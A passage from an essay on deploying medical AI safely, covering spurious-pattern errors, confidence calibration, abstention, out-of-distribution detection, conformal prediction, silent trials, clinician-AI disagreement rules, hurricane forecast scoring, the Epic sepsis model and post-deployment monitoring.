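Their other objection is that the rule could exclude the better model. Suppose that in 1,000 cases one model makes 10 errors, one of them radical, and another makes 30, none of them radical. Humphreys' rule admits only the second. If an ordinary error does one unit of harm and a radical error does *r* units, the first model does 9 + *r* units and the second does 30. The first is therefore better if a radical error is less than 21 times as bad as an ordinary one. Some radical errors may be worse than that, but the rule excludes the first model even when they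 aren't.

The rule also measures the wrong thing for medicine. Two diagnoses can seem very similar but need different treatment, as a harmless mole and an early melanoma do. Confusing them would fall well within most experts' limit for strangeness. Calling the mole a broken leg would be far stranger, but a doctor would notice at once. To protect patients, it makes more sense to limit how much harm an error does, after allowing for the chance that someone will catch it.

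### Whether a theory could predict strange errors

All these methods depend on finding failures in examples. With the theory that Rathkopf and Heinrichs hope will make strange errors predictable, developers could instead look for dangerous patterns in advance. It builds on the philosopher Cameron Buckner's proposal for a theory of *artefacts* in machine learning. Artefacts here are patterns that a model picks up from its data but people would not have used. They aren't always mistakes, and some may be useful for prediction.

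The HLRS post that rejects this hope relies on a puzzle about the invented colour "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. According to the post, Buckner accepts that our reasons for preferring "green" are only pragmatic.

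Similarly, when every COVID X-ray in a network's training data shows both diseased lungs and a printed "R", the network could learn either pattern, because both fit all the examples. According to the post, a theory that predicted which one it learns would need a justified general rule for choosing between patterns that fit the data equally well, which the problem of induction seems to rule out. The post adds that a theory limited to artefacts within a set distance of the truth would have the same difficulty.

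This treats two questions as one. It may well be as hard as the problem of induction to say whether a network is right to prefer one pattern over another. But researchers can study which pattern it will prefer empirically, by training many networks. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks with quite different designs made many of the same errors on line drawings, which suggests that networks' preferences are at least somewhat regular.

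The post is more convincing when it argues that strange errors remain in the gaps in our generalisations, and that when developers eliminate one, another will develop. If so, even a good theory could only suggest possible failures, without guaranteeing that the list was complete. Such a list could still have helped with the collapsed-lung model. Anyone who knew that doctors insert chest drains after diagnosing a collapsed lung, and that most of the X-rays came from patients they had already treated, could have suspected before training that the model might rely on the drains. They would still have had to test the finished model on patients without drains to learn whether it did.

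## Warning signs on the case at hand

Even a careful search before use will miss some failure regions. A radiologist could still avoid some of the resulting errors if the system warned that the model might be wrong about the scan on the screen. Developers can produce such a warning in several ways, the simplest of which is to display the model's confidence.

### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers give each possible answer a score between 0 and 1, and people usually treat the highest score as the model's confidence. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model is right about 90% of the scans on which it is 90% confident.

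Researchers often measure calibration by sorting a model's answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 60 questions and gets 48 (80%) right, and is 60% confident on another 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points. Their average, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points, which is the model's *expected calibration error*.

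A perfectly calibrated model may still not help a radiologist decide which scans to check. If it is right about 90% of scans and reports 90% confidence on every one, the radiologist learns nothing about any particular scan. To be useful, confidence also has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. Developers can often improve calibration after training by rescaling the scores, but Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, point out that this doesn't change the order of the cases. If a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one before rescaling, it still will afterward.

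Varshney raises a more basic problem. A classifier in effect draws a *decision boundary* between the inputs it labels "sick" and "healthy", and its confidence usually grows with distance from that boundary. In one common type of model, confidence at distance *z* is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), which is 73% at a distance of 1 and over 99% at a distance of 5. This is reasonable where the training data include many patients, because sick and healthy patients look alike near the boundary.

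Where there are almost no training examples, the boundary's position depends on assumptions built into the learning method. A patient with a very unusual combination of test results may be far from the boundary just because the results are extreme. The model will then give a near-certain prediction for a kind of patient that was absent from its training data. Varshney therefore recommends always sending rare combinations to a human, regardless of the model's confidence score.

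Language models can also state their confidence as a number. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Only GPT-5 was fairly well calibrated. It got 82% to 84% of the questions right and was slightly underconfident. When the researchers replaced the right option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer", some models still chose a wrong option with high confidence.

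Those models are no longer the best available. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested newer ones using the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, so lower is better. Two models beat the benchmark's only human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst with 0.367. Newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones, so a hospital would have to recheck calibration after each upgrade.

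Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, but its confidence percentages were slightly too low on all four types of question. Its confidence still clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, which matters more to someone deciding which answers to check.

### Letting the model abstain

In *abstention*, a model withholds its answer on a case where it is likely to be wrong and leaves the case to a human. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the model answers. The *error rate on answered cases* is the number of errors among those cases divided by the number answered. With invented figures for 1,000 scans:

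| Coverage | Scans answered | Errors on answered scans | Error rate on answered scans | Scans left to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 70% | 700 | 35 | 5% | 300 |
| 50% | 500 | 15 | 3% | 500 |

Reducing coverage to 70% halves the error rate on answered scans, but radiologists still have to read the other 300, on which the model would have made 65 errors. If they make 45, the total falls from 100 errors to 80. If they make 90, because the scans that are hard for the model are also hard for people, the total rises to 125. The error rate on answered scans is the same either way, so a hospital also needs to know how many errors its staff make on the scans the model declines.

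Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes a chest X-ray model that abstains separately on each of four findings, so it can answer about one and leave another to the radiologist. It abstains when its score is too close to 50%. When it answered 70% of cases, its balanced error, which averages the error rates for patients with and without the finding, fell by 25% to 36%. The benefit persisted when the researchers trained the model on one dataset and tested it on others. This is encouraging for ordinary doubtful cases, but a score near 50% shows only that a case is near the decision boundary, so the model could still answer confidently about the unusual patients Varshney worries about.

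*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a test of abstention on 41,469 Dutch mammograms. The model decided alone whether to recall a woman when it was certain, and two radiologists read the scan when it was not. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the data and evaluated them on the other half.

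The model was certain about 38% of the scans. Its AUC was 0.96 on those and 0.87 on the rest, so its certainty helped identify the scans it could read well. The combined procedure would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, with almost the same number of recalls. Only one cancer found in the original screening would have been missed because the model was certain but wrong.

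These results come from stored scans, so they don't show how radiologists would behave if they read only the scans on which the model was uncertain. For the 38% of women whose scans no radiologist would read, the model would also replace human judgment rather than supplement it. A hospital could keep a human reader for everyone and display the model's answer only when the model is certain. That wouldn't save reading time, but it might keep doubtful answers from misleading the radiologist.

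Handing over a case also takes time, which the emergency doctor with two minutes may not have. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, note that when a decision must be made within milliseconds, the only thing a system can do if it can't give a reliable answer is stop safely.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Having a model abstain when its confidence is low fails when the model is confidently wrong about something new. Developers have therefore tried to detect new inputs directly, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. One common approach measures how far the network's embedding of an image is from its embeddings of the training images. Another treats low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

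Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither approach measures what people want to know. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs needs to represent only the features that separate them, so it need not represent wings. If an aeroplane shares a feature that the network associates with cats, the network may confidently label it a cat, although no person would think the picture resembled the training data.

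In one demonstration, the researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance method distinguished the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The network's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its internal representations of them overlapped. Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar, because a familiar but ambiguous picture can produce it too.

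Li and colleagues improved the distance method by more than 10 percentage points, on average, when they used only the internal features that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images. But the best features for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect. Larger models, more data, combinations of several networks and training on examples of unusual images didn't remove the problem either.

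A hospital can add cruder checks that don't depend on what the network has learned. For example, it could display a warning whenever the patient's age is outside the range in the training data or the scanner is a type that data didn't include. This would catch some unfamiliar cases that the network's own features miss, but only if the records show what makes them unfamiliar.

A model can also misread familiar inputs. The hip-fracture model missed subtle breaks in ordinary X-rays from the hospital where its developers had trained it. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs should not have flagged those X-rays.

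### Training a second model to predict errors

A developer can train a second model to predict when the first one will be wrong. An early example is Risk Advisor, which Lahoti and colleagues published in 2021. They ran the finished model on the cases it was trained on, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained ten sets of decision trees to predict the errors. The method doesn't require access to the first model's workings, so a developer could use it with an opaque model.

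Using ten predictors can separate noisy cases from unfamiliar ones. Suppose their average estimate is that the model has a 50% chance of being wrong about a patient. If all ten estimate 50%, their training data probably included many similar patients, some of whom the model got right and some wrong. The case is *noisy*, meaning that the available information doesn't settle the answer. If five estimate 0% and five estimate 100%, they are extrapolating in different directions, which suggests that their training data included few similar patients and the case is *unfamiliar*.

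Risk Advisor measures this with entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at 50% and 0 bits at 0% or 100%. It subtracts the average of the ten predictors' entropies from the entropy of their average estimate:

unfamiliarity = entropy of the average − average of the entropies

For the noisy patient this is 1 − 1 = 0, and for the unfamiliar one it is 1 − 0 = 1. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. More training examples won't resolve a noisy case, so the model should abstain, but collecting data on more patients of the unfamiliar kind may let developers fix the problem. Risk Advisor can also detect a third source of errors, where the first model is too simple for the task and makes errors in a predictable region.

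Lahoti and colleagues tested Risk Advisor on models trained on data from American heart patients and used on patients from other countries. Its AUC for telling the models' wrong answers from right ones was between 0.72 and 0.79, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for the models' own confidence. It did better than confidence for three types of model and worse for one. On images, it improved AUC by at most 0.02. These gains are useful, but a radiologist relying on such a warning would still miss many errors and get many false alarms.

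The second model also learns from the first model's training data. If a COVID model uses the printed "R" to classify every training image correctly, the second model has no errors to learn from. A developer could train the second model on fresh cases instead, but that would help only if the "R" was misleading in some of them.

### Sets of answers that usually contain the truth

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. It works with any model that scores its possible answers, and the basic procedure is simple.

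Suppose a model has scored possible diagnoses for 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the developers didn't use for training. The scores it gave the right diagnoses are ranked from highest to lowest, and the 90th is 15%. For a new patient, the set of possible diagnoses then contains every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%. If it gives pneumonia 70%, heart failure 20%, lung cancer 6% and everything else 4%, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

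This works because, if the new patient comes from the same population, the score of their correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, in which case the set includes the diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A bad model produces larger sets, which at least show the doctor that its predictions are uncertain.

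But the guarantee is an average over patients. If the sets contain the truth for 95% of patients in nine-tenths of cases and for 45% in the rest, the overall rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

The method can meet its guarantee even if its sets omit the correct diagnosis for more than half of the patients in a failure region. Those sets can be small, because a confidently wrong model may produce a set containing a single wrong diagnosis.

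The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the sets that contain a single answer. Suppose a model produces the set "cancer or no cancer" for 600 of 1,000 scans and gives a single answer for the other 400. The 600 sets can't be wrong because they include both possibilities, so all 100 permitted errors could fall among the 400 single answers, making a quarter of them wrong. And when only one woman in 200 has cancer, answering "no cancer" for everybody would be right 99.5% of the time while missing every cancer.

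Developers can partly address this by setting a separate threshold for each group. If they use only past patients with cancer to choose the score at which "cancer" enters the set, the set will include "cancer" for 90% of women who have it. They can do the same for women with implants. But as with subgroup testing, somebody has to name the group first and find enough past cases. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a 90% rate for every conceivable kind of patient and still keep the sets small enough to be useful.

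### Learning when to defer

All these signals describe the model's weaknesses, but a hospital deciding who should handle a case also needs to know the human's. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 blurry scans right and 85 of 100 scans of women with implants. Radiologists get 60 of the blurry scans right and 95 of the others:

| Who reads what | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Model reads everything | 155 |
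| Radiologists read everything | 155 |
| Model hands over the blurry scans | 145 |
| Model hands over the implant scans | 165 |

A rule based on the model's confidence would hand the blurry scans to the radiologists, because the model does worse on them. This produces the worst result in the table, because the radiologists do even worse on those scans. In *learning to defer*, developers train the hand-over rule on past cases that include the right answer, the model's answer and the human's. Training penalises errors by whichever of the two handled the case, so the rule learns to send the radiologists the scans with implants.

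Training the rule requires records of what radiologists decided on their own, which many hospitals don't have for the relevant cases. A rule trained on senior radiologists' decisions may send a trainee cases that the trainee can't read. The rule will also go out of date if the staff lose skills or the manufacturer updates the model. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, as in supplementary use, the rule can decide only whether to show the model's answer. That could still be valuable, because it would hide the answer when the radiologist is likely to do better alone.

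### Which signals help people

Even an accurate signal can fail to improve decisions, because people may ignore or misread it. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends telling doctors how a model has performed on past cases similar to the one at hand. The recommendation is based on a study of 272 people that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. The paper reports that decisions improved when people were told the AI's record on similar cases, but not when they were told its overall accuracy.

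*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying experiment, which did not involve medicine. American adults recruited online looked at facts such as a person's age, education and working hours, then guessed whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year. They found out after each guess whether it was right. One of the "five ways" was a control group with no AI. The AI by itself was right 80% of the time.

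| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. Both also scored slightly higher than the AI alone, which people in other experiments have often failed to do. The result supports giving people signals about the particular case rather than a general accuracy figure, but it doesn't show that the record on similar cases works better than plain confidence, which did at least as well.

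The researchers trained a decision tree to predict the AI's errors and counted people as "similar" if they ended up on the same branch. The tree's predictions were only 66% accurate, so a better grouping might help more. But a hospital would face the same difficulty as with slice discovery, the software that groups a model's errors. A patient with an unnoticed blood disorder may be grouped with outwardly similar patients on whom the model has an excellent record.

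Behzad and colleagues also tested misleading signals. For half of the AI's wrong answers, they chose people for whom the AI's confidence and its record on similar people were both high. Participants who saw the AI's confidence had about 2.8 times the odds of following these wrong answers as participants who saw only its answer, and those who saw its record had about 1.9 times the odds. When the signals were appropriately low, seeing the confidence reduced the odds of following a wrong answer by about 39%, and seeing the record reduced them by about 45%.

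When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw the record were more likely to follow it than people who saw neither the record nor the AI's confidence. They were somewhat less likely to follow it than people who saw the AI's confidence, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Gurney and colleagues describe the record as especially valuable in these cases, which seems too generous.

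Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in a different task. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, they gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled high, medium or low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels were helpful and by only 2 when they were misleading. People accepted wrong advice labeled high confidence and rejected right advice labeled low confidence.

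The helpful labels were better than any real model could provide. The researchers counted a label as calibrated when the AI was confident and right, or unconfident and wrong. A model calibrated in the usual sense still gets about one in ten of its answers wrong when it is 90% confident. The experiment therefore shows how much people respond to confidence, but probably overstates how much they would gain from such labels in practice.

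### A warning system for mammograms

Radiologists have now tried a warning of this kind. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a system that researchers presented at the Radiological Society of North America's conference in December 2026. It sorts a model's assessments of mammograms into three zones: reliable positives, reliable negatives, and uncertain assessments. When an assessment is uncertain, the system advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement.

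| | Sensitivity | Share of cleared women who had no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three-zone system | 95% | 94.6% |

The article's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%. Either figure would be a remarkable improvement, but the study found no statistically significant difference in specificity, in the share of flagged women who had cancer, or in overall AUC. In a small study, that result doesn't rule out a substantial rise in false alarms. Hall doesn't give the number of radiologists or scans. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, says larger studies and tests on different screening populations are needed.

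Cancer was also far more common among the women in the test than in ordinary screening. When radiologists worked alone, about a third of the women they cleared had cancer. Since they found 61.7% of cancers, roughly 40% to 57% of the women in the test must have had cancer, assuming a specificity of at least 50%. In ordinary screening, where about one woman in 200 has cancer, more than 99% of the women they cleared would be healthy. Radiologists who know that many scans contain cancer may search harder and recall women more readily than usual.

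Hall also doesn't report how often the system put a real cancer in the zone for reliable negatives. Those errors could be the most dangerous, because the radiologist would see both a negative result and an assurance that it was trustworthy. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in an experiment with ordinary AI prompts, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. A study of the three-zone system would need to measure how its false negatives affect radiologists' sensitivity, with enough misplaced cancers to give a clear answer.

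### Failures that produce no warning

All of these signals could fail together for the COVID model that relies on the printed "R". Suppose it assesses a healthy patient at the third hospital, which prints an "R" on every X-ray. The model is very confident that the patient has COVID, because the "R" always accompanied COVID in training. Its internal representation of the X-ray is close to those of its training images, so a distance-based detector does not flag it. A second model's training included no errors on such images. The record on similar cases is perfect, and a conformal set with a threshold set on data from the original two hospitals contains only "COVID".

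Each signal depends on data, and none of these data include a healthy patient with an "R". Adding X-rays from the third hospital would fix this problem, but it wouldn't help with a trigger that is missing from those X-rays too.

Developers can partly test for this using a failure they already know about. For example, they could build a model and its warning signals without any scans of women with implants, then check whether the signals respond to such scans. A signal that doesn't respond has failed the test, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that even one that does could still miss a different kind of unfamiliar scan.

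A warning system that flags most errors may also make people less careful about the rest. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and radiologists with no warning system catch 45 of them, including 9 of the 20 strangest. A new warning system flags the other 80 errors but none of the strangest 20. Radiologists now catch 70% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the unflagged ones, because they have learned to relax when no warning appears. They catch 60 errors instead of 45, but only 4 of the strangest 20 instead of 9.

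## Conditions for starting before the failures are known

A hospital can search its old cases and put warnings on the screen, and some of the model's failures will still surprise it. If it wants to start anyway, it can try to limit the harm from those surprises. It could set itself eight conditions:

| Condition | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A silent trial first | Faults that appear only with live local data | Months without any benefit to patients |
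| A restricted range of cases | Weak spots that testing found, and kinds of patient nobody tested | No help for the patients left out |
| A human who can still decide alone | Confident errors, and having to switch the model off suddenly | Time for unaided reading |
| Errors that people can reverse | Permanent harm | Some of the most valuable uses |
| Outcomes that reveal errors quickly | A failure that repeats for years | Most uses in slow diseases |
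| Monitoring by someone other than the user | Failures that users don't notice | Staff and access to records |
| A threshold fixed in advance for stopping | People explaining away bad results | Some unnecessary stops |
| Disclosure to those affected | Patients bearing a risk they never accepted | Time, and some refusals |

Whether people can reverse an error depends partly on how the hospital uses the model. A false alarm on a mammogram usually leads to another test and an anxious week, while a missed tumour may grow for two years. The hospital can therefore use the model only to add care, for example by letting it prompt a second look at a scan but not cancel one. Radiologists might still miss tumours if they count on the model to prompt them and search less carefully.

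Meeting one condition well can partly make up for meeting another poorly. If people can easily reverse a decision and learn within a week whether it was right, a short silent trial may be enough, because live use will soon reveal most problems. Breast screening outcomes take longer to learn, so a hospital needs more evidence before it starts and tighter limits afterward.

Setting the stopping threshold in advance takes almost no effort, but hospitals may be most tempted to skip this condition. Someone who sees the results first can usually find a reason to carry on, as American clinics did with computer-aided detection (CAD).

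Telling patients that a model may fail in unknown ways doesn't prevent errors, and they can't do much with the information. It would be more useful to tell them who makes the decision, who will investigate an error and whether they can get compensation without proving fault. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, also ask whether doctors should tell patients when the model disagreed. Doing so seems right when the disagreement bears on a choice the patient has to make, such as whether to accept a risky treatment.

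### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients, but the people treating them can't see its output. Researchers record its answers and later compare them with what happened. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that live cases reflect a clinic's real mix of patients, image quality and working habits, which stored data may miss. It also calls for stress tests with inputs such as images distorted by metal implants before the model influences anyone.

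*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed at a children's hospital in Toronto that used ultrasound images to predict whether a child with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on stored images. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on 523 kidneys while the doctors treated the children as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model classified every kidney as blocked.

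The new patients were younger than those in the training data, and more of their blockages were on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the kidney's side barely helped. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, its AUC on the same kidneys rose to about 0.85.

Doctors would see no connection between a file format and a blocked kidney, so the format is close to what Rathkopf and Heinrichs mean by a subtle trigger. The silent trial revealed this trigger without misleading anyone. In live use, doctors would presumably have suspected a model that flagged every child, but they might not have noticed the problem if the format had lowered the AUC only to 0.75.

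The team retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The version that used only images had an AUC of 0.92, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%. Sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup the team could assess. It was 100% for girls, but only six of the blocked kidneys in this trial belonged to girls. Finding all six is compatible with missing nearly 40% of such cases, by the method behind the 3/*n* rule.

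Most silent trials seem less informative than this one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against the clinical truth at the site. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the Toronto trial, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to mivision's *Global Guidelines Needed For Safer AI Use In Medicine*.

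Confirming whether a reading was correct is particularly difficult in screening. If the radiologist and the model both clear a scan, nobody orders a biopsy, and a missed cancer may take years to appear. If the model flags a scan that the radiologist cleared, someone outside the treating team has to review it soon. That person may find a real cancer and would then have to tell the treating team, who otherwise don't see the model's output during the trial. A hospital should plan for this before the trial begins.

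A silent trial also can't show how doctors will respond to the model, including whether they will show automation bias, because they don't see its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can test accuracy, speed and compatibility with local data, but can't directly test whether the software saves time.

### When the human and the model disagree

Once doctors can see the output, they need a policy for disagreements. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes a diagnosis and can proceed if the AI agrees. If it disagrees, another physician breaks the tie. Kempt and Nagel don't want machines to carry the responsibility that normally comes with giving a second opinion, and they worry about doctors who can't explain a diagnosis because the AI behind it is opaque. A doctor who saw the AI's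 answer first could also work backward to match it, so they suggest software that responds only after the doctor has decided.

The rule does well if the errors are independent. Suppose the doctor is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and the model in 90%. Out of 1,000 cases, they agree on 740, of which 20 are wrong, and disagree on 260. A second doctor who is also right 80% of the time settles 208 of the 260 correctly. This gives 928 right answers, compared with 800 for the first doctor alone and 900 for the model alone, and the second doctor reviews only about a quarter of the cases.

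The arrangement does worse if the doctor and the model make errors on the same cases. Suppose the first doctor also gets all 100 of the model's errors wrong. The two now disagree on only 100 cases, and the second doctor gets 80 of those right, for a total of 880 correct decisions. No one reviews the first doctor's other 100 errors, because the model gave the same answers.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement. A doctor and a model can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and if the model is opaque, the doctor can't find out which. They conclude that the rule should require another physician whether the model agrees or disagrees with the doctor. This would make diagnosis slower than it was without AI, which they think may be a considerable reason to reject the rule.

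A doctor and the model can agree and both be wrong, but reviewing every agreement would take a lot of doctors' time. In the first example, a second doctor who reread the 740 agreed cases would dispute 16 of the 20 errors, along with 144 correct diagnoses. A hospital could instead send a random one in twenty of the agreed cases to a second doctor. If the mistakes found there are rare, the hospital has a reason to rely on agreement even without knowing how the model reaches its diagnoses. If they are common, it should review more cases. The sample could still miss errors concentrated in a small group of patients.

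Benjamin Lang has questioned another premise of the argument, that doctors who ask for a second opinion exchange reasons. In breast screening, for example, two radiologists may read a scan separately, and the second reading is valuable partly because it is independent. If a second opinion can be useful without reasons, the model's inability to give them is less of a defect than it seems. But two radiologists who disagree can at least discuss the scan, and disagreement is when the rule calls for a person.

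The hospital could also tell doctors to defer to the model, or let them override it whenever they like. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) criticise both policies, along with the rule of disagreement, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding again.

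Deferring to the AI would ignore what the doctor knows and the AI doesn't. But an unrestricted right to override gives the doctor no guidance on when to use it, and people can override a machine that is right. Pozzi and colleagues cite the Smiler, a roller coaster at Alton Towers in England, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after a human overruled a computerised safety system. Asking another physician takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and that physician might recommend a third treatment. Pozzi and colleagues would rather have the doctor treat the disagreement as a reason to think again, and perhaps settle on a short course of blood thinners.

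That advice is sensible for treatments that come in degrees but less helpful for mammograms, because the radiologist usually has to either recall the woman or not. The rule of disagreement, with a review of a sample of agreed cases, therefore seems better than the alternatives for reading scans when there is time for it. Always deferring to the model would also end supplementary use, because the model would then be making the decision.

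### Hurricane forecasts, scored within days

A forecaster who relies too much on a bad model finds out within the week. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast for each storm every six hours, with positions and wind speeds up to five days ahead. It later compares each one with what the storm did, using a measure called skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

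The baseline is a simple model that uses only data on how past storms behaved and what the current storm has been doing. If the baseline misses the storm's position by 200 nautical miles and the forecast misses by 60, the skill is 70%. A negative score means the forecast was worse than the baseline.

The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time work in 2025, alongside physics-based models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that staff and their partners tested the AI models before using them for any operational decision. Human forecasters still write the official forecast.

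*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that in 2025 Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it did better from two to five days ahead, although the official forecasts there were among the most accurate ever. The official forecasts of storm strength in the Atlantic matched or beat every model. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's path forecasts were as much as 30% better than the official ones at five days, while its strength forecasts were about as good as the official ones.

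The scores also exposed a serious weakness in another AI model, from the European weather centre ECMWF. It predicted paths very well in 2025 but showed no skill at predicting strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Lowry explains that it forecast storms as far too weak. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but so far it covers only the version that produces a single forecast. Forecasters who know about the weakness can use the model for a storm's path and ignore its predictions of strength. Hospitals rarely learn so clearly or so soon where a model fails.

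Quick scoring is less useful for storms stronger than any in a model's training data, because they are rare. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all storms of Category 3 and above from an AI weather model's training data, then tested it on storms of Category 5, the highest category. It couldn't forecast them accurately, although it forecast global weather about as well as a version trained on everything. Versions trained on strong storms from other oceans did somewhat better on the Category 5 storms. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that AI weather models can't extrapolate from weaker storms.

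AI models can still forecast strong storms well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three leading models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use beat the main European physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe. Hogsett also credits AI models with recognising very early the likely path and strength of Hurricane Melissa, one of the three Category 5 Atlantic hurricanes of 2025. The danger seems greatest for storms unlike any in the training data, and average scores are a poor guide to how models handle those.

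Forecasters have some protection even then, because physics-based models don't depend on past storms in the same way, and Hogsett says the two types make different kinds of errors. If an AI model predicts a much weaker storm than the physics-based models do, forecasters have a reason to worry before the storm arrives. A hospital usually has no second system of this kind. Its closest equivalent is a radiologist who has read the scan without the model.

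### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis also develops within days, so a model that predicts it should be easy to score. Epic, which sells patient-record software, supplied one to hundreds of US hospitals. Wong and colleagues published a large outside test of it only in 2021, after those hospitals had started using it. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

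Doctors on a ward could see individual patients get worse, but finding the miss rate required someone to collect and count alerts and outcomes across 2,552 cases of sepsis. The Hurricane Center does this kind of checking every season as part of its job. For sepsis, responsibility was less clear. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the Epic model as one example of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody has clear responsibility for validating, monitoring or correcting a clinical model.

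STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) later tested the original model using only data from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model's AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance. Some of its apparent success seems to have come from detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. Anyone validating a model on hospital records should therefore check when each prediction was made, because a correct alert is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered the test.

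### Monitoring after the start

Hospitals seem to pay less attention to their models once they are in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the model after deployment. Some hospitals may have had one and not mentioned it, and 12 studies is a small sample. Still, it would be surprising if researchers had set up careful oversight and all left it out.

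The evidence on particular methods of monitoring clinical AI is sparse and heterogeneous, according to Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking how often the model raises alerts, how often doctors override it, and patients' outcomes, with separate results for different groups of patients and types of equipment.

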